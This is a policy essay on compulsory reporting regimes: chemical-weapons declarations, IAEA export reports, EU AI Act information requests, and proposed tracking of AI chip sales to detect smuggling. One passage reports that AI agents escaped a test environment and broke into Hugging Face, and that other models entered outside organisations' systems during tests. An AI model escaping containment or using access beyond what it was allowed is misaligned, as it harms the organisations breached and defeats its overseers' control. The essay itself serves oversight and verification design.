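In most countries a company that makes certain chemicals has to report to its government every year, whether or not anyone has asked. The duty comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 with 193 member states. Like Security Council resolutions, the Convention binds only governments, but it obliges each government to make its companies report, whereas the Council only urged governments to help its panels.

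### From the treaty to the factory

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) states that under Article VI each member "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". Article VII requires each member to write the treaty's prohibitions into its own criminal law and to name a national authority, which deals with both companies and the OPCW.

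In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets the government demand information by written notice. It is an offence to ignore the notice without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give a false answer. Companies, universities and government laboratories enter their figures in a secure online database. The national authority compiles them into a British declaration and sends it to the OPCW over an encrypted exchange system, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Britain sent its forecast of 2025 activities at the most sensitive sites on 30 August 2024, 33 days before the deadline, and its forecast for the next two categories on 24 September, 38 days early.

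The company therefore never has to decide whether to help a foreign investigator. It answers its own government under its own law, which gives it a legal ground for disclosing information it might otherwise have to keep secret for its customers. The banks in the Libyan case had no such ground. The national authority also knows better than a panel which companies to ask, because a chemical plant needs permits, pays tax and employs people.

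After the declaration, the OPCW notifies the government of an inspection. The government must let the inspectors in and sends officials to escort them. For the middle category of chemicals, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 96 hours. The inspectors compare the plant's records and equipment with the declaration and look for signs of chemicals that should not be there.

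### What a plant has to declare

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. Schedule 2 lies between them. One of its chemicals, thiodiglycol, goes into inks and dyes, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step.

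A Schedule 2 plant counts if it made, processed or consumed more than the threshold in any of the previous three years, or is expected to next year.

| Schedule 2 chemical | Must declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Amiton (a nerve agent once sold as a pesticide) and PFIB (a toxic by-product of making non-stick plastics) | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
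| All others, including thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

Because of the gap between the two columns, the OPCW has a record of plants that are too small to be worth a visit. But a company could still make 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol at each of several plants and declare none of them. A second kind of declaration partly closes this loophole. Each government must also report national totals for the production, consumption, import and export of each Schedule 2 chemical, and these totals can include plants too small to be declared individually. How well this works depends on national rules. Britain applies no minimum quantity to its totals for Schedules 2 and 3, as the UK government explains in the same annual report, but a country that ignores small amounts would miss these plants.

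A fourth group consists of plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk. Most are not under suspicion, but they have reactors and pipework that a government could convert. They declare a range for their total output and do not have to name the chemicals.

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, nearly 5,000 plant sites were open to routine inspection and the OPCW inspected 241, or about one in twenty. It inspected 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 42 Schedule 2 sites, 19 Schedule 3 sites and 169 plants in the fourth group. There are only a few hundred Schedule 2 sites, so each was much more likely to be inspected than the average site.

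### Late, missing and wrong

The OPCW publishes figures on how punctually governments file their declarations of past activities, which are due by the end of March. The figures for activities in 2022 are in OPCW (2024), those for 2023 in OPCW (2025), and those for 2024 in a later OPCW (2025) report.

| Year of activities | States that had declared | Counted on | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 85 | 31 December 2023 | 68 (80%) |
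| 2023 | 88 | 31 December 2024 | 68 (77%) |
| 2024 | 83 | 31 May 2025 | 69 (83%) |

The improvement in the last row may not be real. The OPCW counted seven months earlier in the year than before, so some late declarations had not yet arrived. It also counted a state as on time if at least part of its declaration was. If the total had eventually reached 88 again, the on-time share would have been 78 per cent.

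Even so, the worst of these figures is well above the 41 per cent of letters that governments answered in the Libya panel's 2024 report, and almost all of the late declarations arrived within the year. The comparison somewhat favours the OPCW, because declarations are routine forms that civil servants prepare every year, whereas panels write to ask awkward questions about a particular ship or crate.

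The panel knows how many letters it sent, but the OPCW's percentages cover only states that filed something. Around a hundred members declare no relevant plants, and most of them probably have none. A few confirm this with a "nil declaration", as three did for 2024. When a state sends nothing, the OPCW cannot tell whether it has no plants or has not looked for them. Compulsory nil declarations would take little effort, and a state that had plants but declared none would at least be making a false statement rather than just failing to file.

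Declarations can also be wrong. Inspectors have arrived at plants that were below the threshold and had been declared only because somebody misread the rules. When the OPCW compares two countries' figures for the same trade in scheduled chemicals, exports and imports often don't match. Most of these discrepancies probably have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, or a diluted mixture that only one country counts. Britain counts every kilogram, which can create a mismatch with a partner that leaves out small amounts. But a diverted shipment would produce the same kind of mismatch, so the comparison is useful for finding diversion only if both countries count in the same way.

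Syria is the worst case, although its false declaration concerned weapons and the government's own sites rather than private industry. It joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW oversaw its destruction. A special team then spent more than ten years questioning the declaration. It raised 26 issues, of which 19 were still unresolved when the Assad government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2025) was still reporting on the team's work almost a year later, and has said that more than 100 further locations may have been involved. Inspectors could tell from samples and documents that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not make Syria complete it.

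### Two channels at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives some trade information voluntarily and some under binding rules. The binding rules are in the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than 140 states have brought into force on top of their ordinary inspection agreements. Each of these states must report quarterly on its exports of certain items, such as centrifuge rotors, reactor vessels and nuclear-grade graphite, stating the item, the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use it. If the agency asks, the importing state must confirm what the exporter reported, so the agency can compare two governments' accounts of the same shipment.

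The voluntary channel includes enquiries about purchases that may never happen. The IAEA's governing board set up Committee 25 to look for ways of strengthening inspections. According to an article in the agency's *Bulletin*, staff proposed to the committee that the board ask all members to volunteer information about exports, refusals of export licences and procurement enquiries, along with relevant information from commercial suppliers. The committee broke up in 2007 without agreeing on recommendations. The agency has since had to persuade governments individually to put it in touch with their companies.

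Outsiders cannot measure what either channel has produced, because the agency keeps the information confidential and there is no public count of discoveries, but older cases show what each kind of information can reveal. In 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without declaring it, and the supplier state confirmed the shipment. Quarterly reports routinely give the agency the exporter's records, which can expose an import that the importer has hidden. In 2004 the agency reported that an Iranian contractor working on an advanced centrifuge had asked a European intermediary about thousands of magnets. No export report would have included that enquiry, because nothing had been exported.

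The compulsory reports are also narrow, covering only equipment made specially for nuclear work. Much of what a secret programme buys, such as vacuum pumps and carbon fibre, has ordinary uses and is not on the list. If a smuggler lies to the exporting government about the buyer, that false information goes into the report.

Voluntary reporting has an advantage that a panel following money from bank to bank lacks. A buyer looking for an unusual pump may write to ten manufacturers, and the agency needs to hear from only one. If each manufacturer had a one in five chance of passing the enquiry on, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This assumes that the manufacturers decide independently and that the buyer does not know which are careless, but in practice the buyer will start with the careless ones. The *Bulletin* article notes that "ethically aware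 companies" are increasingly adopting their own export control programmes, but these companies are the least likely to have made the sale.

### Brussels asks the companies directly

A European Union regulation can bind companies in every member country without national parliaments having to pass it into law. The EU's AI Act is a regulation and covers, among other things, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these providers itself, through its AI Office.

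All such providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that use their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), must also test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with more time for models already on sale, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

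Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. These rules resemble the limits that the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges put on their own orders, and they partly answer the objection that nobody would restrain a panel with compulsory powers.

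The AI Office's first requests are dated 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, and were headed "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A law-firm article on Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, dates them 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on the 26th.

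One set went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and covered protection against model theft, access for outside testers, and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

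Under the AI Act's rules for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company need not answer a simple request, though a false or misleading reply can bring a fine. Only a formal decision makes an answer compulsory. Providers of general-purpose models are under a stricter rule, and Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the breaches that can cost them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Euractiv describes a slower process, in which the Commission sends a second request if the company does not reply and can impose a fine only after that. A company could therefore delay for a while, but it would know that a fine was coming.

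*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to take several steps before it can fine a company. It must send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the documents behind them, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an emergency, the Commission can act before taking these steps, for example by keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach.

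### What the requests brought in

Arab 48 reported that by early October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. On 9 November Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the Commission's August request on safety and that her staff were analysing the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

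If that is accurate, the response rate was 100 per cent, against 53 per cent for companies in the Libya panel's latest figures. The contrast should be discounted, because the recipients were well-known firms with legal departments and a market to protect, while the panel was writing to airlines and shell companies. Virkkunen was also describing her own department's work, and nobody has published the letters or the answers. The copyright group is better evidence, because the Commission chose it partly for having ignored informal questions. Arab 48 counts more than 30 replies without separating the two subjects, but if they include that group, firms that had ignored voluntary requests replied within seven weeks once they were compelled to.

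OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, provide a second comparison. In July 2026 agents built on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents of their own choosing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

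The formal requests left questions open, so on 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A legal duty also cannot produce information that a company never recorded, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

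The scope of the power is also disputed. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in Constantin's report argue that this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official told the press that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The lawyers' reading of the exemption is more natural, but the official's gives a more sensible result, since otherwise a company would have to explain a minor fault in a product but not a break-in during a test. No court has decided the point, and a company that wanted to refuse the November questions could try to rely on the exemption.

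### Duties that produce answers and duties that produce paper

A fixed deadline makes it easy to check who has reported. Forecasts of 2026 activities at Schedule 2 and 3 plants were due on 1 November 2025. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025), drawn up within 13 days of that deadline, lists who had filed. A fixed deadline also means that a request for information doesn't imply an accusation, because everyone has to answer.

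Penalties matter most for companies that would otherwise do nothing, as the copyright requests suggest. They do less to make reports accurate, which depends on having a second source to check them against, such as the importing country's figures, an inspector or an informant. The Commission has tried to provide several such sources. It can evaluate a model itself and demand the same level of access as the provider's own employees, including to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models.

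None of these is much use without staff to run it. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. They could probably read thirty sets of answers, but checking those answers against the models would take far longer, and an unchecked answer is mainly evidence of what the company was willing to put in writing.

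Broad questions tend to produce little useful information. The fourth group of chemical plants takes up 70 per cent of the OPCW's industry inspections, although its declarations do not name any chemicals. This may be justified, because only a visit can show what such a plant does. The AI Act's training-data summary has a similar weakness. Euractiv reported that many developers have published only sketchy summaries, and some none at all. The Commission's August questions on safety also asked about practices, which a company can describe at length without stating anything that could prove false. The November questions asked for numbers, places and model names, so a company that reported four incidents could be proved wrong by evidence of a fifth.

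### When a government does not pass the duty on

The weakest point of the chemical weapons system is its reliance on national law to bind companies. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and the detailed regulations took until the end of 1999. Until then American companies had no duty to report, and the government submitted its industry declarations in 2000, three years late. Before those declarations, inspectors could not visit American industrial plants, and European and Asian companies carried the burden of inspection. The OPCW could remind the government and complain, but it had no way to approach the companies directly.

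The law that Congress eventually passed also allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and bars inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. The treaty contains no such exceptions. A government can thus impose a weaker duty on its companies than the treaty requires, and other governments may do the same.

In 2003 the OPCW tried to deal with missing laws through an action plan that set members a target date and offered help with drafting. Nearly every member now has a national authority, but by the OPCW's counts around 2020, only about three in five had laws covering all the measures it regards as basic. National authorities unsurprisingly spread faster, because a government can name one by letter but needs parliament to pass a criminal law. In countries without such laws, the reporting duty exists only in the treaty, which does not bind companies.

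When persuasion fails, the OPCW's members can restrict a state's rights in the organisation, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the UN. They took away Syria's vote in April 2021, eight years after its false declaration, but Syria did not correct the declaration. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory at short notice. No government used this right in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared being proved wrong in public or facing an inspection themselves.

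As a similar last resort, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. When Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, the agency lost Iran's quarterly reports but kept other countries' reports on their exports to Iran. If both the importing and exporting states must report a transaction, the agency can still learn of it after the importer withdraws, as long as the exporter keeps reporting.

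The EU has most of the leverage over its own members. If a government fails to apply EU law, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The Commission does not depend on national governments to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but it does for most other AI systems. In July 2026 it warned that enforcement would depend on member states naming their authorities and funding them properly (1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

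A Chinese or American developer answers the European Commission because it wants to sell in Europe, and a provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there who can receive the Commission's letters. A developer that never offers its model in the EU has no such reason to reply, and neither does a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only inside its own laboratory abroad.

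## What chip vendors could be made to report

Even a developer with no reason to answer the European Commission needs chips, and few firms can supply them. If those firms had to report what they sold and to whom, an AI monitoring body could learn of a large purchase of computing power without relying on the buyer to disclose it.

### From the designer to the data centre

An AI chip passes through several firms before anyone uses it. A designer draws up the circuits. Nvidia dominates the market, and AMD is its main rival among companies that sell AI chips to others. Both are American, and neither runs its own chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced chips, this is usually TSMC of Taiwan. A packaging company then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory and tests the finished part. Almost all of this memory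 comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A server maker, such as Super Micro or Dell, builds the chips into machines, commonly eight to a machine, and sells them to data-centre operators directly or through distributors and resellers.

Each of these firms has a different part of the record. The packager knows how many working chips it produced and where it sent them. Nvidia knows which server maker or distributor bought them, and the server maker knows which chips are in which machine. The last seller may be the only firm in the chain that deals with the end user. Resellers far outnumber foundries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that one reseller, International Computer Concepts of Illinois, set up an Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia in 2026. If chips went through a company like this, its sales records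 would be more useful than Nvidia's for finding the user.

Chips are easier to count because only a few firms supply the companies that design them. Each chip model needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so a monitoring body with delivery records from TSMC and the three memory makers could estimate how many chips a designer had received and compare the estimate with the designer's own report. To hide part of its output, a designer would need the other firms to falsify their records too.

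A duty to report every delivery from a foundry or packager would also cover chips that their designers do not sell. Google and Amazon design AI chips largely for their own data centres, so a duty to report only sales would miss most of those chips.

American export law already makes foundries look into their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced extra procedures for foundries and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Since November 2026 a foundry has also needed a licence, whatever the destination, to ship certain advanced chips for a designer that the US government has neither approved nor authorised (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A foundry that has to establish who its designers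 are could report the same facts to a monitoring body with little extra work.

### Eight things to report

No single firm could fill in a complete report on a chip.

| Field | Who knows it best | Use to an AI monitoring body |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Designer and server maker | Follow one chip from sale to scrap |
| Model and quantity | Designer | Estimate how much computing power a country has received |
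| Buyer and its parent company | Seller at each stage | Add up one group's purchases from several sellers |
| End user | Last seller | Ask the user to confirm delivery |
| Place of installation | Data-centre operator | Choose sites to inspect |
| Resale | The owner who resells | Keep the record current after the first sale |
| Repair and replacement | Designer or server maker | Avoid counting a replaced chip twice |
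| Loss, theft and scrap | Owner | Notice owners who lose unusually many chips |

Investigators can use the identifier to trace a chip, as they used the serial number to trace the mortar rounds in Darfur. A smuggler can remove or copy a printed label, but recent Nvidia data-centre chips also contain a secret key fixed in the silicon at the factory. Software can make the chip sign a message with this key, which shows that the chip is genuine and that the tester can access it.

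An owner who sends a chip in for repair may unintentionally show the vendor that it has moved, for example if a chip sold to a company in Malaysia comes back from another country. A careful smuggler's customers will avoid the vendor's repair service for this reason, so a vendor would mostly catch the careless ones. Owners should also have to return chips they report as scrapped, because otherwise an owner could secretly sell 100 working chips and report that they had burned out.

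Vendors will object that their customer lists are trade secrets. This is a reasonable concern, because a rival could learn from the reports who was buying, how much and when, and a foreign government could learn where another country's armed forces keep their computers. The body doesn't need prices, and it could often do without names. In one possible design, the vendor supplies a long random number with each chip. The vendor and the operator each combine that number with the chip's identifier to calculate a code, using a function that nobody can reverse, and send the code to the body. If the vendor's code matches one from an operator, the chip has been declared and the body needs no further information. If there is no match, the body asks the vendor who bought the chip.

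Identifiers follow a pattern, so without the random number anyone could calculate the code for every possible identifier and look up which identifier a given code stood for. This design would not hide how many chips a country had, and some governments would regard even that number as secret.

### An invented count of 100,000 chips

The numbers in this example are invented. Vendors report selling 100,000 chips into a country. Operators there declare 88,000 installed, distributors declare 5,000 in stock and owners declare 2,000 scrapped. Together these declarations account for 95,000 chips, so 5,000 are unexplained.

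American rules measure computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. They restrict data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 5,000 unexplained chips could provide more than six times as much computing power.

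The 5,000 chips in the gap may not all be missing. Some may have been on a lorry on the day of the count, or an operator may have forgotten a room of spare parts. The gap can also be smaller than the number of missing chips. Suppose that 3,000 of the 88,000 installed chips were bought second-hand from a neighbouring country, and so were never among the 100,000 sold there. Then 8,000 of the chips sold in the country would be missing, but the gap would still be 5,000. Small clerical errors matter too, because an error of 1 per cent in 100,000 is 1,000 chips, and a cluster of 750 is large enough to matter to the US government.

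Identifiers for individual chips would solve much of this problem. The body could list the chips that nobody had declared, and the vendors' reports would show who bought each one. If the 5,000 undeclared chips went to forty customers in the last week of December, most are probably still in transit. If 3,000 of them went to one reseller in the spring, the body would know to ask that reseller first.

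The monitoring body can check a sale only if it has both the vendor's report and the operator's declaration. Suppose each answers half the time, close to the rate at which companies answered the Libya panel, and that whether one answers doesn't depend on whether the other does. The body can then check only a quarter of sales (0.5 × 0.5). If each answers 95 per cent of the time, it can check about 90 per cent (0.95 × 0.95). If the body also needs a record from a distributor that answers at the same rate, these shares fall to about 13 per cent and 86 per cent.

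Vendors' and operators' response rates are probably not independent, since careful vendors are likely to have careful customers. If each side reported half of all sales, the body could check half of them if both sides reported the same sales, but none if the vendors who answered had sold only to operators who did not. If each side reported 95 per cent, the body could check between 90 and 95 per cent. A high response rate therefore makes coverage predictable, even if the body knows little about who is likely to stay silent.

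Even 95 per cent coverage in the other declarations is too low for a comparison of totals. If the vendors reported every sale, 4,750 of the 95,000 lawful chips would still be undeclared. The body would see a gap of 9,750 chips and could not tell the lawful ones from the 5,000 missing ones. With identifiers and buyers' names, it could at least send a demand to each buyer that had declared nothing.

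The count also needs a starting point, because vendors sold many chips before any reporting duty existed. Operators could declare everything they held on the first day, and vendors could report past sales from their ledgers. Those ledgers may be lost if the duty comes too late. American export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so a vendor may be free to destroy its files on early 2023 sales in 2028. Without those files, the monitoring body would have no sales records to show that an operator had left old chips out of its first declaration. As with Syria's chemical weapons, a false first declaration could cause trouble for years.

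### What American law already requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, comes closest to a vendor reporting duty. Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that sellers also need licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

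Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt in the first five countries if the seller files a monthly report. According to The National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first working day of the next month, so the government would have details of a sale within about five weeks.

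This covers much of the first half of the table above. But the fields do not include chip identifiers, resale, repair or loss, so the reports could help show that chips were missing, though not which ones. The monthly reports also cover the buyers whom the US government trusts most. Other buyers in the five countries have to go through a licence application, which lets officials review the buyer before the chips leave. In countries where sellers need no licence, including most of those in Europe, the rule creates no comparable monthly record.

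The restriction on data centres applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To show that it did not know, the seller has to get information from the data centre about its know-your-customer checks. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

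Unlike a company that ignores a UN panel's letter, a data centre that ignores its supplier's questions may not get its chips. The seller also has a strong reason to press for an answer, because it would be the one breaking the law.

The incentive weakens once the chips have arrived. The seller must warn some buyers that a later change to restricted use needs permission, which the data centre's owner or operator must get. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this duty applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The rule therefore legally covers chips already sold, but nobody has to file regular reports confirming that their use has stayed the same, so the US government depends on operators to come forward. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule could still change.

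### Twenty-seven servers for Kuala Lumpur

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2023 and 2024. This account relies on their allegations, which are not court findings.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui and others gave manufacturers false papers showing that the servers were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, for which American sellers then needed no licence. One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed that the servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of the others emailed a Malaysian government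 official that all 27 had gone on to China.

If each server held eight chips, the order was for 216 chips. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, so one reseller could have caused a gap larger than the 5,000 chips in the invented example.

If sellers had been reporting every month, the manufacturer's report on the 27 servers would have given the true quantity and buyer, and neither would have looked suspicious. The first useful clue would probably have come from adding up Earthmade's orders across manufacturers. Each manufacturer sees only its own sales to Earthmade, but a monitoring body would have seen all of them and could have asked within a few months why one reseller was buying so much for customers in Malaysia and Singapore.

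The end-user field was the false one, and whether checking it would have exposed the smugglers depends on whom they named. If they had named a real company without its knowledge, a letter asking it to confirm delivery would have exposed them within weeks. A shell company they controlled, like the one that owned the Ji Yuan, would have confirmed delivery.

The place of installation is much harder to invent, because the user must name a building and list the chips inside it. Under a monthly duty, the 27 servers would have been overdue on Malaysia's list of installed chips about two months after delivery. Under a yearly duty with the end-of-March deadline used for chemical plants, servers that arrived in January 2024 would not have been overdue until the end of March 2025, after the alleged smuggling had ended. Monthly reporting would therefore be worth the extra work for chips, at least when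 they are new and scarce.

The resale field would have relied on the people who were hiding the resale. Governments could be another source, as the Malaysian official's email suggests. If they had to report re-exports of AI chips, as states under the IAEA's Additional Protocol report exports of nuclear equipment, an official who learned that 27 servers had left for China would have had a legal reason to pass the information on. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of these chips, according to The Vanguard USA, which would give a monitoring body a second record to compare with the vendors' reports.

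The most striking clue was that Earthmade's bank account received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024. Freight companies do not normally pay for the servers they carry. A manufacturer would not have known about these payments, because it dealt only with Earthmade. They would come to light only if a bank disclosed them or if resellers had a duty to report who paid them.

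Even a site visit can fail, because an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can be fooled by fake equipment. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over the alleged smuggling of at least $2.5 billion of servers to China. The defendants are accused of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). One of them, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). Making a sample of the chips sign a message with their internal keys would be a much better test.

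The case also shows a problem with a reporting duty on vendors, because the people accused worked for one. If the allegations are true, a report from Super Micro's sales staff might have been false from the start. This is another reason to collect records from the chip designer and the operator as well as the server maker.

### Locating chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make chipmakers track where their advanced AI chips are and tell the US government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Vendors would then have a continuing record of each chip rather than only a record of its sale. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and by November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times'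 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering it on 3 December. The head of an AI security advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing as high as 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The draft allows inspections of the buildings, written statements by companies, and signals from the chips. Inspections and written statements are already used at chemical plants, and their weaknesses are known. The chips would signal their location when they connect to a network.

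Timing a chip's reply to a message is one way to check its location remotely. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is about twice as far. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in mainland China, but a slow reply is weak evidence of its location because network congestion also causes delay. The chip itself has to sign the reply, or a different machine in Malaysia could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

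The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection needs some caution, but Nvidia's conduct supports it.

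On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, known as neoclouds, must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software lets these companies prove the identity and location of their chips when the US government audits them. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of those Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery.

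It is hard to judge how much the requirement will achieve. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reported that it was not known when the requirement would begin, which generations of chips it covered or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia can presumably refuse further sales, which is a serious threat to a neocloud that wants to grow but not to a reseller that has already sent its servers to China and does not plan to stay in business.

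Nvidia is also checking its own customers. One customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling to China, though it says it complies with export law. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and returned eleven days later. A vendor with a large sale at stake is not the ideal judge of its buyer, and a binding duty would send the same data to someone who did not profit from the sale.

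Smugglers can stop a chip from reporting its location by keeping it offline. A missing report, like a company's failure to answer, is weak evidence of guilt, because some laboratories and government departments have good reasons to keep their computers offline. If they had to register as offline and accept inspections instead, the authorities could more easily identify chips that had gone missing. The bill would let the authorities locate diverted chips but not disable them, and locating a chip would not recover it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect.

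### Chips from makers outside the agreement

Vendors in countries that stay outside an agreement would not have to report. China is the main example, because it has its own chip designers, including Huawei, and its own foundries. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres is close to zero, according to an August company statement cited by The Standard. Complete sales reports from Nvidia would therefore reveal little about computing power inside China beyond the smuggled chips. In October Nvidia called the diversion that the authorities and the press had found "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity. The company has an interest in making smuggling look unimportant, but if the claim is even roughly right, tracing every smuggled chip would still leave most of China's computing power uncounted.

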